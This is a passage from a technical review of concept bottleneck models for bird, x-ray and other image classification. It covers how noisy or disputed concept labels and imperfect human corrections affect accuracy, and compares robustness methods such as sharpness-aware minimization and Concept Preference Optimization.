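That would also explain why the susceptible concepts are so important, since a feature that few other birds have is both useful for identifying a species and easy to lose in noise. For each species, Park and colleagues found the five concepts with the largest weights in the f of a model trained on clean labels. For 189 of the 200 species, all five were susceptible.

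Noise also changed the weights in f. In the clean model, the most influential concepts for Le Conte's sparrow included "white upperparts" and "grey back". Their order was largely the same at 20% noise, but at 40% they had lost much of their weight, and "rufous upperparts" and "grey breast" were among the most influential. The explanations from the model trained at 40% noise would therefore combine unreliable concept scores with weights that favour the wrong concepts for this species.

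### Corrections after noisy training

A correction replaces a score from g, so it can repair only g's mistakes. When a program corrects all 112 concepts, any remaining error comes from f, so the last column of the first table tests f alone. With clean training, f identifies 99.8% of species from the recorded concept values. After training with 40% noise, it identifies 53.1%, which is worse than the clean model without any corrections (74.3%).

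The order of the corrections does not change this ceiling. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that choosing well which concepts to correct can cut the error more than tenfold compared with choosing at random, for the same number of corrections. Park and colleagues tested several of Shin and Jo's selection rules, including correcting the most uncertain concepts first. Better rules raised accuracy after fewer corrections, but more noise lowered the ceiling under every rule.

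Correcting a few concepts helps most when label noise is moderate. Correcting ten randomly chosen concepts raised species accuracy from 74.3% to 76.8% in a model trained on clean labels, from 50.3% to 62.1% at 20% noise, and from 4.0% to 6.3% at 40% noise. Correcting one concept that was highly susceptible to noise could add about ten percentage points at 20% or 30% noise. But finding the most susceptible concepts requires comparing the model with one trained on clean labels, and a developer who had that cleanly trained model would use it instead.

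Even the 99.8% is optimistic for a person looking at a photograph, because the program inserts the species-wide votes. The CUB workers' own answers matched those votes only about 82% of the time, according to Saralajew and colleagues.

Park and colleagues also deliberately set up to 25 randomly chosen concepts to wrong values. The model trained on clean labels lost little accuracy after a few wrong corrections, but models trained on noisy labels, which most need correction, lost much more.

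In an earlier test of this kind, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that CEMs withstood a few wrong corrections on CUB but ordinary CBMs did not. The CBM result seems to conflict with the tolerance of Park's clean model. One likely reason is that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues corrected whole groups of related concepts at once, so a single mistake about wing colour could make several values wrong. They also trained their models jointly.

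"Concept Embedding Models: Beyond the Accuracy-Explainability Trade-Off" suggests that a CEM tolerates wrong corrections because even the "wrong" concept vector contains information about the species. If so, the tolerance comes from leakage. Wrong corrections barely affected models with extra unnamed features, but right corrections had little effect on them either, so resistance to wrong corrections is useful only if the model still responds to right ones.

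### Why random flips are a poor model of disagreement

Random flips make the correct answer harder to detect without changing what it is. Take all the photographs that look alike to the model, and suppose that a share p of them have the label "red belly" before any flips. A "present" label survives with probability 1 − γ, and an "absent" label becomes "present" with probability γ. The new share is

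p(1 − γ) + (1 − p)γ = γ + (1 − 2γ)p.

A model that predicts this share and answers "present" above 50% depends on how far the share is from one half, which is now

γ + (1 − 2γ)p − ½ = (1 − 2γ)(p − ½).

For any γ below one half, this has the same sign as p − ½, so the 50% threshold still separates the same images, though the signal is weaker. At γ = 0.4, bellies that were always labelled red are now labelled red 60% of the time, and bellies that never were are labelled red 40% of the time. The formula also explains why concept frequencies became so similar in Park's noisy data, where most concepts appeared in roughly 2,000 training images at 40% noise.

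When label errors only weaken a signal, more data can recover it. If 40% of labels are random errors, the majority of five labels is right 68% of the time and the majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. Adding annotators here brings the label closer to the correct answer, whereas in the earlier example of rufous bellies, which had the same percentages, it brought the label closer to the more popular definition.

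The benchmark's own cleaning method, a majority vote within each species, would undo much of this noise. With CUB's roughly 30 training photographs per species, more than 99.9% of the concept labels would match their original values if the vote were retaken after 20% random flips, and about 82% would after 40%.

Annotators who share a definition that differs from the user's have another effect. Suppose belly colour runs from 0 (clearly brown) to 1 (clearly scarlet), with bellies spread evenly along the scale. The model's user calls a belly red above 0.4. The annotators all call it red only above 0.6, and they apply that threshold without error. They differ from the user on 20% of bellies, the same share of labels that random flips at γ = 0.2 would change.

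| Position on the colour scale | User's answer | Chance that the training label is "red" with 20% random flips | Chance that the training label is "red" with stricter annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Not red | 20% | 0% |
| 0.5 | Red | 80% | 0% |
| 0.8 | Red | 80% | 100% |

With enough data, a model trained on the randomly flipped labels learns a cut-off of 0.4, the same as the user's. A model trained on the stricter labels learns a cut-off of 0.6, and more labels from the same annotators only make that estimate more precise. If only a share s of annotators are strict, bellies between 0.4 and 0.6 are labelled "red" with probability 1 − s, so the model's cut-off is 0.4 when s is below one half and 0.6 when s is above it. Adding random flips would not change which of the two cut-offs the model learns.

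Real disagreement can persist even as researchers collect more labels, as Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found when they had people rate whether one sentence follows from another (cited in *What Majority Labels Hide*, 2026). Models of annotators have long allowed for such disagreement. *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds* (Welinder, Branson and colleagues, 2010) describes each annotator by competence, expertise and bias, and uses the differences to find groups among them. Flipping labels at random imitates only a lack of competence, not differences in expertise or bias.

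The usual accuracy measures may not reveal a shifted definition. If the strict annotators also label the test images, the model's concept accuracy can be close to 100%. Species accuracy may not fall either, because f was trained on the same strict labels and can use them consistently. The problem appears when a user sees a score near 0 for "red belly" on a bird whose belly looks red to them. If they change it to 1, f receives a value that occurred in training only with redder birds, and it may switch from the right species to a wrong one.

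Random-flip experiments therefore probably exaggerate how much disagreement harms predictions, and they do not measure how it changes the meaning of a score. They also start with labels that already contain choices between definitions, because the "clean" labels for CUB are the species-wide votes. The 96.5% concept accuracy that Park and colleagues report measures agreement with those votes.

### Tests with less random errors

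Chew and colleagues observe that research on label noise often assumes labels flip at random, or with a probability that depends only on the true label, because the causes of real annotation errors are poorly understood. Research on CBMs has largely made the same assumptions. Very few studies of CBMs appear to use real disagreement between annotators, and none appears to compare shared differences in definition with the same amount of random noise.

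Park and colleagues also tried other patterns on CUB. In one, a flip to one concept also changed the next concept in the list. In another, the program corrupted labels within groups such as wing colour. Species accuracy fell about as much as with independent flips, and concept accuracy fell slightly more at high noise levels. Grouped errors resemble a confusion between red and rufous, but the program chose them at random for each image, so no simulated annotator consistently preferred one answer. The researchers also ran a test in which they corrupted concepts only where they had changed the species label. They acknowledge that real errors may be related in more complex ways.

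*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came a little closer to real annotators by using the certainty ratings that CUB workers had recorded. It flipped 10% of the labels with the highest certainty rating, 20% of those with the next highest, and up to 40% of those with the lowest. Species accuracy fell from 75.3% to 73.3% for a jointly trained CBM and from 80.0% to 70.4% for a CEM. Concept quality, measured by AUC (the chance that an image with a concept scores higher than one without it), fell from 0.94 to 0.88 for the CBM and from 0.95 to 0.83 for the CEM. This test makes errors more common where people were unsure, but the direction of the errors is still assumed to be random.

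Penaloza and colleagues also point out that labels can be wrong even when annotators make no mistakes. Developers routinely crop training images at random, and a crop can remove the tail while "striped tail" stays in the labels.

Collins and colleagues collected new labels for CUB in which people stated how likely each concept was, and found that concept-based models did not handle these labels well. The labels record each person's uncertainty more directly than disagreement between annotators. Even when several experts have labelled the same medical images, developers can remove their disagreement from the data before training. *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis* (2024) used the lung scans from LIDC-IDRI but averaged the radiologists' scores for each concept. A model trained on those averages cannot distinguish a nodule that every radiologist rated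 as moderately spiky from one that some rated as smooth and others as very spiky.

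## Corrections from people who are uncertain or mistaken

Noisy training labels limit how much even perfect corrections can help. The person making the corrections can also introduce errors, because they may be unsure or wrong, or may use a word like "rufous" differently from the people who labelled the training data.

### What an oracle leaves out

Most tests of interventions still use an oracle that inserts the dataset's recorded values, as *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) does. Unlike a person, the oracle always gives a definite answer, even when the relevant part of the bird is hidden. Its answers also come from the same labelling process as the training labels, so they always follow the definitions that the model learned. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, call it unrealistic to assume that people can tell when a correction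 is needed and always make the right one.

*Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) tested a CBM for cancer imaging by replacing only the wrong concept values. This raised the diagnostic AUC by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for the lung nodules in LIDC-IDRI. The paper acknowledges that the test assumes someone already knows which values are wrong. A radiologist who disagreed with a recorded value would have made a different correction.

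### Two people correct the same concept

A small example shows when such a difference matters. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, give the effect of one correction in a model with a linear label predictor as

change in score = (c − q) × w,

where q is the predicted concept value, c is the value that replaces it and w is the concept's weight. When f is choosing between two species, w is the difference between the concept's weights for them.

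Suppose f scores species A 0.5 points above species B. The model gives "red belly" a score of 0.6, and the concept's weight is 2 points higher for A than for B. One birder calls the belly red and sets the score to 1, which raises A's lead by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, to 1.3. Another calls it rufous and sets the score to 0, which lowers A's original lead by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, to −0.7, so the output changes to B. The table repeats the calculation with a smaller weight and with a larger initial lead.

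| A's lead before correction | Weight of "red belly" in favour of A | A's lead if set to 1 | A's lead if set to 0 | Do both birders get the same species? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.3 | −0.7 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 3.8 | 1.8 | Yes |

The two corrected leads always differ by w. The birders therefore get different species only if A is behind by less than w when the concept is set to 0. This is most likely when the concept has a large weight and the two species' scores are close, which is also when someone has the most reason to check the concepts.

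Correcting concepts in groups can widen the gap between the two birders' results. If answering "rufous" also sets "rufous belly" to 1, and that concept favours B by 1.5 points, the results differ by 3.5 points instead of 2.

An unsure birder could enter a probability p. In the first row, A's lead would be −0.7 + 2p, so the output changes from B to A at p = 0.35. Someone who says the belly is "possibly red" could get either species, depending on whether they mean 30% or 40%. An oracle test would insert only one value for this photograph, so it would not show how the output depends on p.

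### Simulated uncertainty in digits and x-rays

Collins and colleagues were the first to study what happens when the person correcting a concept-based model is unsure. They let people, or programs imitating them, replace a concept score with any probability from 0 to 1. They began with UMNIST, a dataset in which they could control the uncertainty exactly.

Each UMNIST example contains ten images of handwritten zeros and ones, and the task is to count the ones. The ten concepts are whether each image shows a one. A setting called δ controls the uncertainty. The program replaces the label of a zero with a random number between 0 and δ, and the label of a one with a random number between 1 − δ and 1. It then blends each image with an image of the other digit to match the new label. For example, a one with a label of 0.8 becomes a blend of 80% one and 20% zero.

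CBMs and CEMs trained on certain labels gained much less from uncertain corrections, even at low δ, and CEMs lost a great deal of accuracy at δ = 0.6. Arithmetic suggests why. Suppose someone supplies all ten values for an example with eight ones, and f simply adds them up. (The real f was a small neural network.)

| δ | Average value for a one | Average value for a zero | Average total for eight ones | Difference between eight ones and seven | Typical random variation in the total |
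|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 7.4 | 0.8 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 6.8 | 0.6 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 5.6 | 0.2 | 0.73 |

At δ = 0.6, eight ones add up to about 6.2, so an f trained on certain labels would predict six. A model trained on uncertain labels can learn that a sum of about 6.2 usually corresponds to eight. Collins and colleagues found that training with δ at 0.2 or 0.4 made CEMs more accurate when δ was 0.4 or 0.6 at test time, after corrections to half of the concepts.

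Too much uncertainty in training made the models worse, and the last two columns suggest why. As δ grows, the difference between neighbouring counts shrinks and the random variation increases, until the labels contain too little information to learn from. At δ = 1 they are entirely random. A model can learn to interpret hesitant answers only if its training labels still distinguish "probably present" from "probably absent".

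The researchers also trained models on only half of the UMNIST concepts. Corrections then made the CBMs less accurate, and uncertain corrections made them worse still. CEMs performed better, so most of the study's later experiments use CEMs.

The other simulation used CheXpert, a collection of chest x-rays. The task was to predict from 13 concepts whether an x-ray was free of findings. Adding the same kind of random uncertainty made corrections less useful, and training with uncertainty recovered some of the loss. About 5% of CheXpert's own annotations are labeled "uncertain". Corrections worked better when these labels were set to any value above 0 at test time than when they were set to 0, the same value as "no". Changing the value used in training had little effect, partly because there were so few of these labels.

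Artificial uncertainty may not resemble human uncertainty. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) recorded people's uncertainty about handwritten and synthetic digits. For much of the synthetic set, soft labels generated by a model did not match what people saw. Classifiers trained on human soft labels reproduced people's uncertainty better than those trained on yes/no labels, and much better than those trained on the generated labels. These labels were for digits, not for concepts in a bottleneck.

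### Turning "probably" into a number

Collins and colleagues had to turn the CUB workers' certainty ratings into probabilities before using them as corrections. They tried several values for "probably" and found that the choice could change the accuracy of corrected CEMs dramatically. Nobody knows which value the workers had in mind, and it may have differed from worker to worker.

Workers also gave only one confidence rating for each group of concepts. A worker who rates a beak as "probably" dagger-shaped may be certain that it isn't rounded and hesitate only between "dagger" and "pointed". Collins and colleagues call this narrow uncertainty, as opposed to broad uncertainty, which covers every option in the group.

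The difference is large for groups with many options. CUB has 15 belly colours. Suppose a worker chooses red and marks the answer "probably", which the researcher takes to mean 70%. Under broad uncertainty, red gets 0.7 and each of the other 14 colours gets 0.3, so the values add up to 4.9. Under narrow uncertainty, red might get 0.7, rufous 0.3 and the rest 0. Treating the uncertainty as broad made corrections substantially less effective, probably because it made the workers seem less sure than they were.

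Collins and colleagues also compared individual answers with population-level labels, which average the soft labels for all photographs of a species. Corrections were much more effective with population-level labels. Training on population-level labels also worked best, even when test-time corrections were noisier individual answers, as long as the training labels were only moderately uncertain.

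As with class-level labels, some of the improvement may come from hints about the species. Someone looking at one photo of a bird with its back to the camera could not supply these averages.

### Asking people for probabilities

Collins and colleagues collected new labels for part of CUB's test set to avoid guessing what "probably" meant. They recruited 89 people through the online platform Prolific, and each person labelled all 28 groups of concepts for two photographs, giving 4,984 annotations. For each group, people ticked every option they found plausible and dragged a bar to show how likely each one was. The resulting dataset, CUB-S, records who gave each answer, unlike CUB.

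Several people labelled some of the same photographs, and their answers varied considerably, especially on difficult concepts such as wing shape and wing pattern. This is direct evidence of disagreement on the field's main benchmark, although the researchers give examples instead of an overall rate. About half of the photographs were ones that their CBMs and CEMs had repeatedly misclassified, so CUB-S is probably harder to label than CUB as a whole.

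The researchers measured each annotator's calibration as the average gap between stated probability and accuracy, taken over groups of answers with similar probabilities. Most annotators seemed reasonably well calibrated, and a few were very poorly calibrated. But this average makes annotators look better calibrated than they are, because it includes many easy answers of 0% for rare attributes such as purple. Suppose someone correctly gives 90 attributes a probability of 0% and gives another ten a probability of 80%, but only four of those ten are present. The average gap is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, which looks excellent even though the person was badly overconfident about the attributes they thought were present.

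Across all annotators, attributes given low probabilities were correct more often than stated, and those given high probabilities were correct less often. Collins and colleagues suggest that people ticked only a few options to save effort and rounded high probabilities up to 100%. The most common values were 0 and 100, with another peak at 50, where the bar started. Some of the apparent uncertainty therefore comes from the form people filled in.

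These results also depend on what counts as correct. Collins and colleagues compared the answers with the original CUB annotations averaged over each species, and they warn that these averages are not definitive. Someone who correctly describes an unusual bird can therefore appear overconfident, and the figures combine errors of judgment with differences in definition. The researchers looked at the pictures and found that some annotators did make clear mistakes.

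### Corrections that turned right answers wrong

Collins and colleagues then used the CUB-S answers as corrections, applying them either in random order or in an order called Skyline. Skyline used the true species and the person's answers to choose, at each step, the correction that most raised the probability of the right species. Nobody could do this in practice, but it gives an idea of the best that one-at-a-time corrections could achieve.

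CEMs handled these answers poorly. Under Skyline, accuracy rose quickly with the first corrections but fell with the last ones, so answering every question led to worse predictions than stopping earlier. Some corrections changed a correct species prediction to a wrong one. Concepts such as the colour of the upperparts tended to come last under Skyline, and people also spread their answers widely on these concepts. Training on uncertain labels reduced the drops in accuracy but did not remove them, and ordinary CBMs did worse than CEMs.

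However, a correction can make the prediction worse even when the person is right. According to Lai and colleagues, earlier work found that correcting only some of a model's mistakes can leave the prediction worse than correcting none. In a linear model, this happens when two mistakes cancel out. For example, if one wrong concept score adds a point to the right species' score and another subtracts a point, correcting only the first lowers that species' score.

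Lai and colleagues measured both effects of corrections in CEMs for breast ultrasound. They averaged the increases in prediction error (harm) separately from the decreases (useful gain), so that

average error after correction = average error before + harm − useful gain.

Two readers had labelled the concepts independently, and a more senior reader settled their disagreements. Some corrections based on these final labels still made predictions worse. In one benign case, correcting the lesion's shape or margin improved the prediction, but correcting its calcifications worsened it.

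Lai and colleagues compared models trained for the average correction with models trained for the worst one, where both started from the same uncorrected predictions. Worst-case training reduced harm in all 21 comparisons but reduced useful gain by more. On the largest of the three datasets, harm fell by 0.039 and useful gain by 0.073. A model that barely responds to corrections can look safe on a test that counts only the harmful ones. The models in this study predicted concepts poorly, so the balance between harm and useful gain might differ in better models.

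### Experts who are right 80% of the time

*Measuring What Matters* tested mistaken corrections on a CBM that sorted pictures of fictional robots into two types by their body parts. A program simulated an expert who was right 80% of the time on each concept. A language model that looked at the pictures provided another set of corrections and was right about 80% of the time overall. The table gives the CBM's accuracy when its concept list contained everything that determined a robot's type.

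| Source of corrections | No corrections | Up to one concept | Up to three concepts | All uncertain concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert, 80% right on every concept | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model, about 80% right overall | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

Additional corrections did no harm when they were perfect, but when they came from the simulated expert, one was better than several. This is probably because a person who is right 80% of the time improves only the concepts that the model gets right less often. Once the model's worst concept has been replaced, further answers may introduce more mistakes than they remove. In two of the three other kinds of model tested, correcting every uncertain concept with the expert's answers made accuracy lower than making no corrections.

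The expert and the language model made about the same number of mistakes, but the language model's were concentrated on whether the robot had knees. This concept needed correcting most often, and the language model did no better than chance on it. Across two versions of the concept list, the expert's corrections gave the CBM 42% of the benefit of perfect corrections, while the language model's gave it 11%. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers about knees, the gains swapped too. A person whose definition of one important concept differs from the dataset's would also concentrate their errors on that concept, so their overall accuracy could be a poor guide to how much their corrections help.

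Pugnana and colleagues simulated human answers for CUB from the workers' confidence ratings. Asking these simulated, error-prone people about concepts gave no advantage, even though the system could learn when to ask.

### What real people do with corrections

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let people correct CBMs themselves. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images as melanoma or a harmless growth. They could move a slider for each concept and watch the model's prediction change. Seven of the twelve used the sliders, making 93 changes in total.

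These changes maintained or improved the accuracy of the concept values but mostly did not improve the model's diagnoses. Only 14 of the 93 changed the predicted diagnosis. The doctors' own accuracy was 78.6% among those who made changes and 78.0% among those who made none, but the study was far too small to detect a difference of that size. Furby and colleagues suspect that the model and the doctors gave weight to different concepts.

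In nearly half of the changes (45), people chose a value in the middle of the slider or changed the same concept more than once, apparently to see how the model would react. An oracle test treats every change as a correction, so it doesn't measure this use of the controls.

The doctors agreed with the model 82% of the time when they changed nothing, although it was right on only 70% of the images in the study. When they did change something, they agreed with its original answer 66% of the time. Furby and colleagues conclude that using the controls helps people judge how far to trust the model. But the doctors may have used the controls more when they already disagreed with it.

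In a second study, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a CBM. Half of them could correct its concepts, and 23 did. Corrections improved the model's advice only when the researchers had deliberately made the model less accurate.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two larger studies with 705 participants in total. In one, people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent using concepts open to interpretation, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone". In the other, people told apart two species of sparrow using visible features, such as a striped chest. Each person judged ten items, of which the model got eight right, and the models used only six concepts.

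| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI support | 76% | 73% |
| Accuracy with the predicted label only | 81% | 79% |
| Accuracy with the label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Accuracy with concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |
| Wrong concept values that people changed | 22% | 33% |
| Right concept values that people changed | 9% | 5% |
| Accuracy on items where people changed a concept | 82% | 88% |
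| Accuracy on items where they changed none | 83% | 79% |

Here, a concept value is "right" if it matches the dataset's annotations and "wrong" if it doesn't. People left most of the wrong values alone, whereas an oracle would have corrected them all. About a third of those who could change concepts never did. With sparrows, people were more accurate on items where they changed a concept, but with emails they were not. They also changed nearly twice as large a share of the right values with emails as with sparrows, though some of those changes may reflect a different reading of "time pressure" rather than a mistake.

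This fits the idea that corrections help more when people agree about the concepts, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of agreement. The emails were also more familiar to participants than the sparrows, and people may have been more engaged on the items where they made changes. Bogani and colleagues also made the sparrow task easier than the usual benchmark by choosing only photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible and checking CUB's species-wide labels by hand.

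## Training methods that tolerate wrong concept labels

Corrections at test time cannot repair a label predictor that learned from bad labels, so researchers have also tried to make training less sensitive to such labels. Their methods assume that each concept has one correct label in each image and that some recorded labels are wrong.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

Training adjusts a network's weights, step by step, to lower its loss. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Park and colleagues applied to CBMs, favours weights whose loss stays low even if they shift slightly. With w for the weights and ε for a small change to them, it minimises

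max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of loss(w + ε),

where ρ sets the size of the largest change considered. Each training step has an inner and an outer part. The inner part looks for the change that raises the loss most. An exact search would be too slow, so SAM moves a distance ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest: ε = ρ × gradient / ‖gradient‖. The outer part computes a new gradient at w + ε and uses it to update the original w.

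Suppose one solution has a training loss of 0 but sits in a narrow valley, where the loss rises by 10 times the squared distance from the solution. Another has a loss of 0.05 but sits in a wide valley, where the loss rises by only 0.1 times the squared distance. Ordinary training favors the first because its loss is lower. SAM favors the second because its highest loss within a distance of ρ = 0.1 is 0.051, compared with 0.1 for the first.

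SAM is usually thought to help because memorising scattered wrong labels requires finely tuned weights. Park and colleagues support this explanation with a proof for a simplified version of SAM in a two-layer linear network. In that setting, SAM penalises large weights and activations more heavily as the prediction error grows, which limits how much the network can adjust to fit a label that contradicts the rest.

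The table gives species accuracy on CUB, and accuracy in naming the animal on AwA2, for independently trained models.

| Labels flipped | CUB, ordinary training | CUB, SAM | AwA2, ordinary training | AwA2, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 79.0% | 86.5% | 87.8% |
| 20% | 50.4% | 54.2% | 82.3% | 85.7% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 41.9% | 46.5% |

Overall concept accuracy rose by less than one percentage point in every case. On CUB, however, accuracy on the concepts most susceptible to noise rose from 66.5% to 70.3% at 20% noise and from 39.6% to 43.7% at 40%, while accuracy on the other concepts hardly changed.

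On CUB, SAM helped most when there was no added noise. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered accuracy by 24 points with ordinary training and 25 with SAM, so SAM improved the classifier without making it less sensitive to noise. On AwA2, the same noise lowered accuracy by 4 points with ordinary training and 2 with SAM. SAM's effect also depends on the network. When Park and colleagues used a vision transformer as the concept predictor on CUB, SAM added 4 points with clean labels and 16 at 20% noise (from 31.1% to 47.3%). At 40% noise, no independently trained model on CUB identified more than 5% of species, with or without SAM.

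On CUB, SAM helped jointly trained models only slightly. These are the models whose concept scores correspond least to the concepts they are named after. At 40% noise, SAM raised their concept accuracy from 57.3% to 57.9%.

Park and colleagues also compared SAM with two other methods: label smoothing, which replaces labels of 1 and 0 with less extreme values, and symmetric cross-entropy, which adds a second loss term to limit the effect of wrong labels. At 20% noise, species accuracy was 50.4% with SAM, 48.0% with symmetric cross-entropy and 46.8% with label smoothing. But SAM reached 54.2% in the main experiment, where the researchers tuned it differently, so gaps of this size may reflect tuning. At 30% noise, SAM and symmetric cross-entropy were about equal.

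### Correcting the most uncertain concepts first

SAM leaves many concepts wrong, so Park and colleagues combined it with a rule for choosing which ones to correct at test time. The ideal order would start with the concepts that noise had damaged most. As a substitute, they ranked concepts by entropy,

H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q),

which is highest when the concept score q is 0.5 and zero when it is 0 or 1. The table shows species accuracy on CUB after a program corrected ten concepts per image.

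| Training | Order of corrections | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random | 76.8% | 62.1% | 6.3% |
| Ordinary | Highest entropy first | 87.0% | 82.0% | 10.7% |
| SAM | Random | 81.1% | 65.6% | 7.1% |
| SAM | Highest entropy first | 90.9% | 85.1% | 12.4% |

At 20% noise, the better correction order added about 20 points of accuracy, and SAM added about three. Five corrections in this order raised the ordinary model to 71.2%, close to the accuracy of a model trained on clean labels and given no corrections.

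Park and colleagues prove that ranking by entropy approaches the ideal order if f is linear, all concepts have about the same weight, and uncertainty is proportional to error. Equal weights are unrealistic, since their own models weighted some concepts far more than others. In their data, entropy rose with the damage from noise among the susceptible concepts, but not consistently among the rest.

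The corrections came from an oracle rather than a person. If annotators disagree about whether rufous counts as red, "red belly" will have high entropy on a rufous bird and come early in the list, but the person correcting it may use either definition of red.

A shifted definition causes the opposite problem. In the earlier example, the user calls a belly red and stricter annotators do not. A well-calibrated model trained on labels with 20% random flips scores the belly 0.8, with an entropy of 0.72 bits out of a possible 1. If the model learned from the strict annotators instead, it scores the belly near 0, with almost no entropy, so the concept would come near the end of the list even though it is the one the user would want to change.

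### Concept Preference Optimization

Penaloza and colleagues changed the training loss. Their Concept Preference Optimization (CPO) adapts a method for training language models on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. CPO needs no new preference data because, at each step, it draws a set of yes/no concept values from the model's own probabilities and treats the recorded labels as preferable to the drawn ones. It therefore assumes only that the recorded labels are better than the model's guesses, not that they are correct.

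For a single concept, let p be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label and p′ the probability it gives to the drawn value. With σ for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, the loss in its basic form is

−log σ(log p − log p′).

If the drawn value matches the label, p′ = p and the loss is always log 2, so the model learns nothing from that concept at that step. If it differs, p′ = 1 − p, and the loss simplifies to −log p, which is ordinary cross-entropy. A mismatch happens with probability 1 − p, so on average

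CPO gradient = (1 − p) × cross-entropy gradient.

CPO therefore multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the recorded label. The cross-entropy gradient with respect to the raw concept score has size 1 − p, so CPO's has size (1 − p)².

Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels disturb the CPO gradient no more than they disturb the cross-entropy gradient. This does not explain why CPO should tolerate noise, because halving the cross-entropy loss would satisfy the same inequality. CPO also shrinks the gradients from correct labels, and it shrinks them more, so the relative influence of wrong labels grows. If the model gives a correct label a probability of 90% and a wrong one 10%, the gradient from the wrong label is nine times as large as the gradient from the correct one under cross-entropy and 81 times as large under CPO.

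The gradient formula also implies that CPO moves scores towards the middle. If a share r of similar images are labelled "present", training with cross-entropy leads to a score of r, while training with CPO leads to a score of q, where q / (1 − q) = √(r / (1 − r)). For r = 0.8, q is 0.67. This fits the researchers' observation that CPO models were less certain about most concepts. For one bird's white underparts, the CPO model gave a score of 0.71 and the cross-entropy model gave 1.00.

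The experiments are more encouraging than the proof. The table shows results for jointly trained CBMs on CUB. Penaloza and colleagues tested random flips, the certainty-based flips described earlier, and label changes within groups such as wing colour.

| Training labels | Species accuracy, cross-entropy | Species accuracy, CPO | Concept AUC, cross-entropy | Concept AUC, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
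| No added noise | 75.3% | 80.0% | 0.937 | 0.952 |
| Flipped according to certainty | 73.3% | 79.3% | 0.876 | 0.913 |
| 20% of groups altered | 71.9% | 79.3% | 0.851 | 0.893 |
| 40% of groups altered | 68.2% | 78.0% | 0.652 | 0.695 |

CPO protected species predictions much better than concept predictions. With 40% of groups altered, the CPO model lost only two points of species accuracy, but its concept AUC fell almost as much as the cross-entropy model's. Leakage is a likely reason for this difference.

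Without added noise, CPO raised a CBM's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5% on AwA2 and from 28.3% to 31.0% on CelebA, where six concepts could not fully determine the task's 256 classes. The CBM's concept AUC rose on AwA2 (0.959 to 0.971) but fell on CelebA (0.873 to 0.857). CPO raised the accuracy of CEMs by 2.8 points on AwA2 and by less than one point on the other two datasets. When the researchers flipped 10% to 40% of labels at random, CBMs trained with CPO lost the least task accuracy overall, and CPO models usually had the best or second-best concept AUC.

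The researchers then corrected concepts in order of uncertainty. Without added noise, CPO models continued to perform better than models trained with cross-entropy on CUB and CelebA as corrections accumulated. On AwA2, the cross-entropy models performed better after roughly 8 to 15 corrections. Randomly flipping concept labels hardly changed the CPO models' performance curves on CUB and CelebA until noise reached about 40%. On AwA2, a probabilistic CBM, which represents each concept as a distribution, did better after corrections but made much worse predictions before them.

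Some of CPO's advantage may come from other differences in training. Penaloza and colleagues randomly replaced 25% of concept values with recorded ones while training the CPO models and the CEMs, but apparently not the ordinary CBMs trained with cross-entropy. Replacing values this way teaches f to use corrected values, which could improve the intervention curves on its own. The gains were also smaller in sequential training, where the species loss cannot affect the concept scores. On CUB without added noise, CPO raised a sequential model's species accuracy from 73.0% to 74.1% and its concept AUC from 0.928 to 0.931.

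### Removing or repairing doubtful labels

Another option is to leave doubtful labels out. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026) tested missing and wrong labels in models that several institutions train together without pooling their data. On ASIA, a small artificial dataset about lung disease, hiding 90% of the concept labels lowered concept accuracy by 1.8 points. Corrupting 30% of labels lowered it by 1.1 to 2.4 points across the settings tested. A missing label therefore seems to do less harm than a wrong one. But the experiment hid labels at random, whereas a developer removing disputed labels would remove mostly borderline cases.

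*Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes how to repair a model without fully retraining it when someone finds wrong labels after training. The method uses influence functions, which estimate how the weights would have differed if particular training labels had been different. The repair has to update g and then f, because changing g alters the scores f receives. The same method can add people's test-time corrections to the training data. But someone still has to decide which labels are wrong. A person who relabels every rufous belly as "not red" would move the model towards their own definition, whether or not the original labels were mistakes.

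### When a robust loss meets a minority reading

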